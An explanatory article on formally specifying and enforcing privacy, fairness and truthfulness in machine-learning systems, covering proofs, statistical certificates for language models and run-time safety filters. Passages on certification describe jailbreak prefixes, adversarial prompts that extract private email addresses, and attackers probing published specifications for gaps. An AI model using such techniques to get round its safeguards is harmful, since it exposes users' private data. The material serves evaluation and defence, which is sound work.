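# Formal specification and enforcement of privacy, fairness and truthfulness in machine learning systems

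## What it means to specify and enforce a requirement

Formal specification means stating in mathematics or logic what a system must do or must never do, precisely enough that a person or a program can check whether it complies. Enforcement makes the system comply, either through a design that rules out the bad behaviour or through a component that monitors the system while it runs and intervenes. Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon have applied such methods to hardware and software. Researchers now want to do something similar for privacy, fairness and truthfulness in systems that learn their behaviour from data, including the language models behind chatbots, but they disagree about how far this can succeed. Some want these requirements written as formulas and backed by proofs or statistics. Others would adapt the run-time controllers that keep robots from acting unsafely. A third group doubts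 that any formula captures what people mean by "private" or "fair".

### A car that must keep its distance

A *requirement* is what people want of a system, stated in ordinary language. For example, people want a self-driving car not to run into the vehicle in front. To build and check the car, an engineer turns the requirement into a *specification*, a precise condition that is meant to express the requirement and that the system either meets or fails. A very simple specification would be that the gap to the vehicle ahead is never less than 2 metres.

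The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping on motorway-type roads, contains both kinds of statement. Its general clause requires the system to be "free of unreasonable risks" to occupants and other road users. A later clause sets the minimum following distance at speeds up to 60 km/h as the car's speed multiplied by a time gap. For cars and light vans, the time gap grows from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. A car doing 60 km/h (16.67 metres per second) must therefore stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle ahead. The minimum is never less than 2 metres, even at very low speeds.

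The formula prevents collisions only if its assumptions hold, chiefly that the sensors measure the gap correctly and the brakes work as well as expected. Suppose two cars are travelling at 60 km/h with the prescribed 26.7 metres between them. The leader brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the follower reacts half a second later. If the follower brakes equally hard, it uses about 8 metres of the gap and stops safely. If worn tyres halve its deceleration, it needs about 31 metres and hits the leader. In both cases the follower obeyed the formula until the leader braked, so the crash results from a false assumption about braking.

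Some of these assumptions appear in the regulation as duties. The sensors' declared range must allow for wear over the vehicle's life, and the system must check itself continually for faults. The regulation also makes exceptions for things no controller could prevent. When another car cuts in and makes the gap too short, the system restores it "at the next available opportunity", without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. The duty to avoid hitting a car that cuts in applies only under listed conditions, one of which is that the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The controller enforces these requirements by slowing the car to keep the distance and making an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent.

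Software engineers have long distinguished requirements, domain assumptions and specifications. In Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 definitions, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* reproduces, a requirement expresses a wish about the world, a domain assumption describes how the world is regardless of the machine, and a specification is a wish that a machine can directly implement. This distinction explains how a system can meet its specification and still fail. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, gives the example of a door that should admit only authorised people. The door's computer cannot detect who is authorised, so the specification says to unlock when someone enters a valid password. That works in an office where staff keep their passwords to themselves. In a care home where residents share passwords because they forget them, the software still meets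 its specification but lets unauthorised people in.

The password here is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what is really meant. Easterbrook argues that requirements in general concern things the machine cannot access directly, so using a proxy is normal. Proxies differ in how far they can diverge from what they stand for. A radar reading of a gap, for example, is a very good proxy for the gap.

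### Runs and safety properties

One checks a specification against a system's *runs*, or *traces*. A run records one execution from first input to last output. For the car, it is the sequence of positions, speeds and gaps over a journey. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) modelled a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends repeats its last state) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. Such a condition, which can be judged on each run separately, is called a *trace property*.

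In the technical sense used in this framework, a safety property forbids some bad thing, and any violation shows up within a finite stretch of the run and cannot be repaired by anything that happens later. Formally, P is a safety property if, for every run σ that violates P, there is some i such that the first i states of σ, followed by any continuation β, still violate P. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls that opening stretch a bad prefix. For example, if the gap must never fall below 2 metres and it shrinks to 1.9 metres three minutes into the journey, the journey violates the requirement however careful the driving is afterwards.

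A *liveness* property, by contrast, requires that something good eventually happens. "The car reaches its destination" is a liveness property because a car that hasn't arrived might still do so, which means no finite record can refute it. The rule about restoring the gap after another car cuts in is similar if it has no deadline. "Restore the gap within ten seconds" is a safety property, because any violation is on record once the ten seconds have passed. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

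Safety in the technical sense has little to do with injury; serving customers in order of arrival is also a safety property. Safety properties matter for enforcement because a monitor can detect a violation when it occurs, even from a single run observed only up to that point. For a car, that is too late. With 2.1 metres left and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car still meets the specification but is about to break it. Control engineers therefore work with a *safe set*, the states from which some course of action avoids the forbidden states permanently.

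### Three strengths of assurance

A *guarantee* is a justified statement that a specification holds, under listed assumptions, either always or with a stated probability. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) treats it as a contract under which the learned component must deliver certain guarantees whenever its inputs satisfy certain assumptions. The alternative, writing down the correct output for every possible input, is infeasible for all but trivial uses of machine learning.

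The strongest kind of assurance is a proof that covers every permitted input. It replaces testing inputs one by one, which could never be finished if there are infinitely many. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the traditional task as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that in environment E, system M satisfies property P. For a learned model, Wing replaces the environment with data, giving D, M ⊨ P. D then has to describe data that the model has not yet been given, and someone has to justify that description.

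A bound that holds with a stated probability is weaker but often attainable. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 cases at random from a system's actual use and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 3 in 10,000 or more, this result would occur at most about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.9997 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.05. The tester can then state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that still allows up to 300 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the sample, which is false when a user deliberately looks for failures.

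Plain test results come last. They record what happened on the cases someone chose to try. One failure refutes a claim about all inputs. However many tests pass, they support the claim only to the extent that the cases were well chosen.

Even carmakers rely heavily on the weaker kinds. In June 2026 a United Nations body adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. According to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), manufacturers must run audited safety processes, carry out credible tests and supply structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A formula can specify following distance, but for driving as a whole the regulators ask for an argument that the risk is acceptable.

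### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Programmers don't write these weights by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training, in which developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. For text, the model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The trained model holds a great deal of information, true and false, some of it about identifiable people. This information is spread across the weights, with no separate entry for each fact that an engineer could look up or delete.

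Post-training then makes this raw model usable. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward often reflects human preferences, but for mathematics and code it can come from an automatic check of the answer. A reward based on human preferences is a proxy in the sense used above, because it uses people's approval of an answer as a substitute for accuracy or discretion.

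The model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A separate step picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Because of this randomness, the same question can produce different runs. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. There are far too many possible runs to inspect. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of distinct replies 100 tokens long is 10 to the power of 500. Many recent models use the same procedure to write a long stretch of intermediate reasoning before they give an answer.

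The public generally uses systems built around one or more models, with filters on inputs and outputs. Bengio and colleagues use "scaffolding" to mean extra software that lets a model plan, pursue goals and interact with the world. Scaffolding turns the model into an *agent*. Some of the text the model writes is then a command, such as to search a database, run a program or send an email. The scaffolding carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A run therefore contains actions as well as words, and some actions, like sending an email or deleting a file, cannot be undone.

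### What the car has and the chatbot lacks

The requirement that a car keep a safe distance is easy to specify and enforce for three reasons. Sensors measure the distance. Engineers know the dynamics, meaning how the state changes when the car brakes or accelerates. And everyone agrees that collisions belong in the *failure set*, the states the specification forbids.

These advantages carry over surprisingly well to cars that contain learned parts. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, discusses an emergency-braking system that uses a neural network to recognise obstacles in camera images. The network itself is hard to specify because nobody can define "a car" in terms of pixels. Seshia instead specifies the behaviour of the whole vehicle, which must always stay more than a minimum distance from any obstacle. This condition does not mention the network's inputs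 or outputs. It also separates misclassifications that create real hazards from those that never bring the car near anything. The approach requires a physical quantity, distance, whose meaning does not depend on how the network classifies the image. Privacy, fairness and truth each lack something that this approach needs.

"Do not reveal private facts" resembles a safety property, because a disclosure happens at a definite point in one run and cannot be undone, but its failure set is hard to specify. A hospital's assistant may properly send a patient's diagnosis to her surgeon, while sending the same sentence to her employer is a breach, so a list of forbidden sentences is not enough. The transcript also contains only part of the relevant state, which includes who is reading and what they already know. The dynamics are unclear too, because a postcode, a birth date and a job title may each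 be harmless alone but identify one person when combined. A filter for telephone numbers is easy to build, but it would block a restaurant's number and allow "she lives in the blue house opposite the school".

"Treat groups fairly" is a *hyperproperty*, a condition on a set of runs, rather than a trace property. One refused loan seldom shows whether a lender treats two groups alike, so one must compare runs. Fairness also has no single definition, and so no single failure set to target. Seshia separates three families of definition: similar individuals get similar outcomes, outcomes do not depend on group membership, or the decision would have been the same in a counterfactual world. Wing points out that some reasonable notions of fairness are incompatible. Measuring fairness is hard too, because a lender may have no record of applicants' group membership and may know "creditworthiness" only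 through proxies such as past repayment. A model that passes an audit on this year's applicants will be used on a different population next year, and someone has to define in what sense the two populations must be "similar".

People agree more readily on what "say only what is true" means. Most accept that a wrong date is wrong, though predictions, opinions and jokes need separate handling. But no sensor can detect truth in general. The text is fully recorded, but the facts that make it true or false lie outside it. A reference database helps for the questions it covers. The model's own probabilities describe which words are likely to follow which, so a popular error can score well. Engineers can compute these next-token probabilities exactly, which they cannot do for the motion of a tyre on a wet road. However, the probabilities govern how a string of tokens grows, and truth is a property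 of claims. The words "the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" are a false claim on their own, but putting "it is a myth that" before them or "is what many schoolbooks used to say" after them removes the false claim. A prefix counts as bad only if no continuation can repair it, so whoever specifies truthfulness as a safety property must first decide where a claim ends.

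## The case for proofs and statistical guarantees

Advocates of formal guarantees know that privacy, fairness and truth are hard to specify, but they distrust relying on testing alone. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, explained the reasoning for a research programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. AI developers mostly assess their systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Dalrymple objects that benchmarks rely on statistical assumptions that are strictly sound only for an infinitely large test set. Programs that play Go far better than any human still lose to certain odd strategies, and a system more capable than its testers could reach many situations that no tester thought to try. A proof also covers untested situations that fall within its assumptions. When Dalrymple wrote, fewer than 0.4 per cent of papers at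 the top AI conferences mentioned proof or similar methods.

*Position: Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI* (2025) argues that formal methods give firmer grounds for trust than intuition, bug-hunting or benchmarks. Engineers could use them to prove that a trained model has a desired property, steer training towards that property, or explain how the model works internally.

### World model, specification and verifier

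*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Seshia, Wing and others, gave the approach its usual name. Its design has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The *specification* defines, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks the system against the specification and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. The certificate shows that the specification holds relative to the world model or, if the model includes chance, gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

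The hospital assistant may send a patient's diagnosis to her surgeon but not to her employer. A simple world model could consist of the staff and outside accounts, the records each account has received, and a list of who is treating whom. Sending a record adds it to the recipient's account. The specification could require that anyone who holds a patient's record is treating that patient. To prove this, the verifier must show that the condition is true at the start and that no step the model allows can make it false. The proof fails because a surgeon who hands the patient over to a colleague still holds the record but no longer treats the patient, so the condition becomes false even though nobody has leaked anything. The specification should instead require that the recipient was treating the patient when the record arrived. With that correction, and a rule that the assistant checks the treatment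 list before sending, the proof works for any number of patients and messages. It still doesn't cover a surgeon who reads the diagnosis aloud in a lift, because the world model doesn't include speech.

Advocates count this as a benefit because the failed proof exposed a mistake in the specification before anyone used the system, and an auditor can find the remaining assumptions in the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical essay, compares the approach to the physical models structural engineers use to estimate tolerances in bridges, but adds that a formal safety specification goes far beyond what those engineers attempt.

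In this design, a large neural network must supply a proof with each action it proposes. A small trusted program, which advocates call a gatekeeper, checks the proof and allows the action only if the proof is valid. The network can compute in any way, and no one has to prove anything about its internals. This works because checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it takes enormous ingenuity. For instance, a DNA synthesiser could be restricted to sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The gatekeeper would only have to check that the requested sequence is on the list, not judge whether it is dangerous.

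*May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a small working prototype for verifying programs that language models write. The tool generates a condition for every function call that could do damage, and the model has to prove that each condition holds. The case study dealt with path traversal, a weakness in which an input such as "../../" makes a program open files outside its permitted folder. GPT-4's ordinary Python code had this weakness. With the tool, the model wrote code in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, and the code provably avoided the weakness on the first attempt, using 3,350 tokens. The user didn't have to write any formal logic because the safety property was fixed in advance and concerned file names, which a program can inspect completely.

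### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

The traditional objection to proofs is their cost. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, and a computer-checked proof shows that it does exactly what its specification requires. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) note in *The proof is in the spec* that the proof took years of expert work. Most software companies could never have afforded that work.

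Language models have made proofs easier to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the formal-methods firm Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs until something crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes an arbitrary input to the library.

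The researchers took their specifications from these tests. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they converted the fuzz tests automatically into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB makes the program fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 entry points and defines failure as a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). Each proof covers all of the more than 10 to the power of 150 million possible inputs of that size, of which a fuzzer can try only a negligible fraction.

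The assumptions are fairly restrictive. The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design much less common in servers than Intel's x86, running on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. They cover only the specified entry points, so a program that calls the same library in another way may still crash it. "Does not crash" is also a weak property, since a decompression library that always returned the wrong file would satisfy it. In one case the researchers proved something stronger, that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

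Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a proof checker. A typical binary of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because Rocq checks every step. While writing them, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

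Other projects show a similar fall in the time and money that proofs require. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports a 7,800-line proof about a compiler that took about 96 hours with Claude, while a comparable proof had taken its author several months by hand. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published end-to-end proof of a complete x86 program running on Linux. Because the proof is about the binary, it doesn't require trusting the compiler. In pure mathematics, Anthropic's agents took eleven days to put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that the six billion tokens used would have cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable public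 model. A human-led project with the same aim had a five-year grant of £1 million.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that proof now speeds up development, since a person can accept AI-written code without reading all of it. Its author, a formal-methods specialist, worked alone with many AI agents to build and verify a system from the application down to the chip design. The author concedes that one specialist's experience may not carry over to other people.

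In its 2026 call for proposals, ARIA sums up the advocates' view as "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes this line in describing Keystone, a project that ARIA funds under the call. Keystone's researchers want to build verified software for running language models for many customers at once. One danger is an isolation failure, in which information from one customer's conversation reaches another customer whose queries use the same processor. Engineers can already state this privacy requirement precisely, but it concerns the software around the model, so a perfectly isolated chatbot could still repeat somebody's diagnosis that it had memorised in training.

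### Cheap proofs make specifications the scarce part

If a machine can prove almost any true statement about a program, the remaining work is to decide which statement to prove. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people used to ask how to prove a given property and now ask what they can prove about a given system. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, find that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, people spent most of their effort on definitions and statements, which they reviewed over dozens of rounds. A theorem's statement may be only a few lines long, but someone may have to audit a thousand lines for a whole cryptographic protocol.

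Delegating that work to the model is risky, as Tolmach and Klaus show with an example from algebra. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) is 9 times 5, which is 45. Researchers gave an AI translator the false claim that it is 51 and asked for a formal version. The translator added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so a proof checker would accept a proof of the formal version even though the original claim is false. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics passed the computer's check for well-formedness, but only 60.5 per cent meant the same as the original.

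The 123 libraries don't provide much evidence on this point, because their specifications took almost no new work. Volunteers and companies had already written the fuzz tests, and "does not crash" means the same thing for an XML reader as for an image decoder. No comparable collection exists of machine-readable statements about who may learn what from whom, or which differences between two groups of loan applicants are acceptable. Advocates see this as a reason to start writing them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* divides its funding between long-term work on foundations and teams that apply today's tools to consequential problems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, expects AI to make verification affordable for many infrastructure components, and ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance.

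### Proofs about the network itself

Some requirements concern what the network has learned, and for these it would help to verify the weights directly. A network alternates weighted sums with simple non-linear steps. The most common such step, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero ("off") and leaves positive numbers unchanged ("on"). Once a verifier fixes which ReLUs are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check, but there can be too many combinations to check one at a time. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights each. Each network had, in principle, about 2 × 10^90 on-off patterns, and the method ruled out most of them without examining them individually.

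Faster methods calculate a range of possible values for each neuron and pass the ranges forward through the network, but they lose precision. Suppose two neurons both output the same value x, between 0 and 1, and a third neuron subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a calculation that keeps only the ranges gives "between −1 and 1" because it doesn't record that the two values are equal. Over many layers, such errors accumulate until the final range is too wide to prove anything. Verifiers then split the problem into smaller cases, which brings back some of the combinations that the faster methods avoided.

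According to Dalrymple in 2023, formal methods using these techniques had reached networks with more than 10^8 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers). This figure overstates the state of the art because the properties verified are usually narrow. A typical one is local robustness, which means that no slight change to the pixels of one particular photograph alters the network's label for it. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) call such properties "toy specifications" and consider direct verification fundamentally incompatible with modern language models because it does not scale to them, loses too much precision, and needs access to weights that the leading companies keep secret. Qwen-3 (4B), a small model they tested, has four billion parameters, 40 times Dalrymple's figure. Even if a verifier could handle a model of that size, someone would still have to define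 "reveals a private fact" in terms of the model's inputs and outputs.

### Training that may end without a model

Statistical guarantees avoid most of these obstacles, since they need only examples of the system's behaviour. In 2019 Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed a way to build them into training. They called the results Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The person who uses the algorithm supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, defined so that g(θ) ≤ 0 when the model θ is acceptable, and a tolerated error probability δ. If a(D) is the model that algorithm a produces from data D, the algorithm must satisfy

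Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the random draw of the training data. With δ = 0.05, at most one training run in twenty may produce an unacceptable model.

Suppose a hospital wants a model that removes patients' names from letters before researchers read them, and will tolerate a name being left in at most 5 per cent of letters. The algorithm randomly divides the letters into two parts. In *candidate selection*, it uses one part to search for a model that edits the letters well and looks likely to pass a later test. It cannot use the same letters to certify the chosen model, because if it tries thousands of models, some will do well on those letters by luck, and the search favours those models.

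The *safety test* therefore uses the letters held back. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and the candidate leaves a name in 30, or 3 per cent. The true rate over all such letters might be higher. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ

true rate ≤ observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, so the margin is √(2.996 / 2,000), or about 3.9 percentage points, and the true rate is at most about 6.9 per cent. Because this bound exceeds the hospital's limit of 5 per cent, the algorithm returns no model and reports "no solution found".

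Most training methods always return a model, however poor. Thomas and colleagues consider it essential that a method be able to return none, because no method can guarantee an acceptable model when the data are too few or the requirement is impossible to meet. In the hospital's case, more data would help. If the observed rate stayed at 3 per cent, about 3,750 test letters would bring the bound down to 5 per cent. A sharper inequality would also help. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it works for any bounded quantity. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes puts the bound just over 4 per cent, so the same model would pass. The hospital must choose its inequality before it sees the result, so that it cannot pick whichever one gives the answer it wants. It also must not keep testing new candidates on the same 1,000 letters until one passes, because eventually one will pass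 by luck.

A Seldonian algorithm's 95 per cent guarantee limits how often the procedure releases a bad model, but it doesn't limit the chance that a released model is bad. For example, if every model available for a task is unacceptable, the algorithm will return nothing in at least 95 per cent of training runs, as promised, but every model it does return will be bad.

Fairness constraints fit the same scheme but need more data, because each quantity compared has its own margin of error. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects 12 per cent of creditworthy women and 9 per cent of creditworthy men in tests on 1,000 of each. To keep the total error probability at 5 per cent, the lender allows 2.5 per cent for each group, and each margin grows to 4.3 points. The lender can then guarantee only that the women's rate exceeds the men's by no more than 11.6 points.

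Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on the records of about 43,000 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance-exam scores. Standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. When the Seldonian versions had enough data to return a model, they kept the difference in average error between men and women within the chosen limit, with some loss of accuracy. The researchers also applied the approach to insulin doses for simulated diabetic patients. In both tasks, undesirable behaviour could be measured directly from the data, as a prediction error or a blood-sugar level, whereas someone has to mark every name in the hospital's letters by hand.

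### Certifying a finished language model

A company that buys access to a language model cannot retrain it, but it can use a random sample of prompts to bound the probability of an acceptable reply. In the usual procedure, as Chaudhary and colleagues describe it, the tester defines a probability distribution over prompts, draws N of them independently, counts the k acceptable replies, and computes an interval that contains the true probability with, say, 95 per cent confidence. Most certifiers use the Clopper-Pearson method, which includes in the interval every probability that would make the observed count reasonably likely. This requires no access to the model's weights, and Chaudhary and colleagues report that Amazon already uses such certification.

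Some of the same researchers had earlier used this method for *counterfactual bias*, where a model treats people differently only because of a characteristic such as gender or race. The tester writes a set of prompts that differ only in that characteristic, such as requests to describe a male nurse's day and a female nurse's day. The tester then adds the same randomly drawn text to the start of every prompt. This text may be a *jailbreak*, a passage designed to make a model ignore its safety training. A detector checks whether the replies differ in a biased way. The certificate bounds the probability of biased treatment over the random draw.

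Fairness is a hyperproperty, but the certifier treats the whole set of replies as one observation, which is either biased or unbiased, so the usual statistics apply. Small samples give wide intervals. If a tester draws 50 random prefixes and finds bias with 5 of them, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from 3.3 to 21.8 per cent. If the tester finds none, the upper limit is still 7.1 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the detector's verdicts are correct. The detector is often another language model, and if it misses a subtle kind of stereotype, a larger sample will only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

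Researchers used to write a separate program for each certificate, which made the certificates hard to compare or audit. Lumos is a programming language for writing the specifications behind such certificates. A Lumos program represents possible situations as a graph of nodes joined by links. For harmful conversations, each node is a question that invites a dangerous answer, and links join questions with similar meanings. The program picks a random path through the graph and asks the model each question in turn. Because linked questions are similar, the conversation stays on topic. The specification requires that the model give no harmful answer at any point. The same few commands can generate driving scenes for a model that reads images, or sets of prompts for a bias test.

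The published results are mostly alarming. Chaudhary and colleagues asked Qwen-VL, a model that accepts images and text, what an autonomous car should do when turning right in the rain. It gave incorrect and unsafe answers with a probability of at least 90 per cent. Llava, a similar model, sometimes advised driving ahead when a road barrier was dangerously close.

The researchers also tested whether Qwen-3 (4B) reveals private email addresses when prompts try to extract them. For each prompt, they used a second tool that calculates bounds on the chance of a leak from the model's token probabilities, which covers every possible reply rather than one sampled reply. They then sampled over prompts in the usual way and found, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model has at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing the information. This requirement is about as easy to specify as any privacy requirement,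 because email addresses have a recognisable form and the testers knew which ones were private.

### Prompts that the certificate does not cover

Each of these bounds holds only for the distribution the tester sampled from. A new version of the model needs a new certificate, and so may the same version once people start using it differently. If the change in use is small, the bound weakens by a limited amount. For example, if no set of prompts is more than 10 percentage points more likely in real use than in the test, a certified failure rate of at most 6.9 per cent can rise to at most 16.9 per cent. But somebody has to justify the 10 points, and there is seldom any data on future prompts. Conformal methods, which set an error rate for a system's answers by calibrating it on past cases, similarly assume that new cases resemble old ones.

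Attackers choose their prompts deliberately instead of drawing them at random. Chaudhary and colleagues certify a probability of failure instead of trying to prove that failures never occur, because they accept that some are inevitable in so large a space of inputs. A failure rate of 3 per cent may be tolerable for an ordinary user, but someone who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The attacker can then reuse the prompt that worked and share it with others. Testers can include known jailbreaks in the distribution, and the Lumos privacy test uses adversarial prompts, but an attacker can read the published specification and look for something it omits. The system may then leak on nearly every prompt the attacker sends, even though its certificate is still correct.

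## The case for borrowing run-time safety filters from control theory

A certificate can bound how often a system fails, but it can't stop a failure that is about to happen. Control engineers build components that can. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while flying an F-16 fighter, and the jet dived. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system took over and pulled it up. The system only had to track the jet's path, allow for how sharply it could climb, and act while the jet could still miss the ground, so it needed no proof about how pilots behave.

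Some researchers want similar protection around chatbots and AI agents. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, argue that the consequences of a reply depend on what the user does next, so nobody can judge them from the reply alone. In their example, a child whose parents are out asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. "Pour the kernels into a bowl" is harmless advice by itself, but a few messages later the bowl goes into the microwave, and it may be metal. A system that looked ahead would have specified a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

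On this view, safety means steering a process through time. Bajcsy and Fisac treat a user's preferences as something to maximise, and critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, as constraints that the system may never trade away.

### When it is too late to brake

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, set out the vocabulary that the various methods share. The *state* x is a list of quantities that is enough to predict how the system will behave, such as a car's position and speed. The *dynamics* give the next state:

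x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k).

Here u is the control the system chooses, such as how hard to brake. The disturbance d covers what the system does not choose, such as wind, a worn motor or an error in the model. Engineers either give d a probability distribution or assume only that it stays within certain bounds. If they assume bounds, they can aim for a guarantee that holds even for the worst disturbance within them.

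The safe set excludes states from which failure is unavoidable. In *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) calculate its boundary for a car that can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared and is heading for an obstacle. At speed v, the car needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop. At 6 metres per second, that is 3.6 metres, so the car is outside the safe set once the obstacle is closer than that.

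A safe set contains no failure states, and from every state in it, some control keeps the next state in the set under every permitted disturbance. Engineers call this second property *controlled invariance*. It is useful because a condition on a single step is enough to guarantee safety at all future steps.

It is usually easy to find some safe set, but hard to find one large enough for the machine to do its job. A robot vacuum cleaner that is standing still and touching nothing can stay safe by never moving, but then it cleans nothing. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

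### A filter around an untrusted controller

A safety filter has three parts. The *fallback policy* acts only to avoid failure, for example by braking to a stop. The *monitor* checks whether the fallback would still work after each action that the main controller proposes. The *intervention rule* lets the action through if it passes this check, and otherwise replaces it with the fallback's action or another that passes.

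Hsu and colleagues prove by induction that such a filter keeps the system out of the failure set permanently, provided the fallback would work from the starting state. The filter approves a proposed action only if the fallback will still work in the next state. If the action fails this check, the filter can use the fallback, which works from the current state and will therefore still work from the next. Either way, the fallback remains available at every step, even if the filter never uses it.

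The proof holds for any main controller, whether it is a pilot, a neural network or a hostile program. The filter also doesn't always need full knowledge of the surroundings. If a robot is in a building it has no map of, the filter can treat unseen space as occupied and reject any action after which the robot could not stop within the space its sensors have found to be empty.

A filter with a poor fallback still gives safety, but it has to intervene often. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by the states in which each filter stays inactive. Planning ahead can make up for a very cautious initial definition of safety. Hess and colleagues describe a filter that starts with a definition under which a car is safe only when it has stopped short of the obstacle. At each moment, the filter searches for a braking plan that reaches such a state within 1.5 seconds. Since the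 car can stop from 7.5 metres per second in that time, the filter permits any speed up to that limit if there is enough distance left to brake.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The most thorough method computes the largest possible safe set. The engineer chooses a margin function g(x), which is negative exactly when x is a failure state. The distance to an obstacle is a typical choice. The *value* of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible:

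V(x) = max over policies, min over disturbances, min over times t ≥ 0, of g(x_t).

The largest safe set consists of all states with V(x) ≥ 0. In the braking example, the best policy is to brake fully, so V is the distance left after stopping. A car travelling at 6 metres per second needs 3.6 metres to stop. At 8 metres from the obstacle, its margin is 8 and its value is 8 − 3.6 = 4.4. At 3 metres, the margin is still positive, at 3, but the value is −0.6.

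For more complicated systems, a computer works backwards from a final time H. It starts with V_H(x) = g(x) and repeats

V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max over u, min over d, of V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }.

V, the smallest margin from now on, is the lesser of the present margin and the smallest margin that follows the best available action. The computer recalculates V in this way until its values stop changing. The filter then allows an action if V would be non-negative in the worst possible next state, and otherwise substitutes the action that maximises V.

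This calculation comes from the theory of pursuit games, which Rufus Isaacs developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. It models the disturbance as a pursuer trying to force the system into the failure set. The guarantee therefore covers deliberate attacks as well as bad luck, provided the attacker stays within the model's limits.

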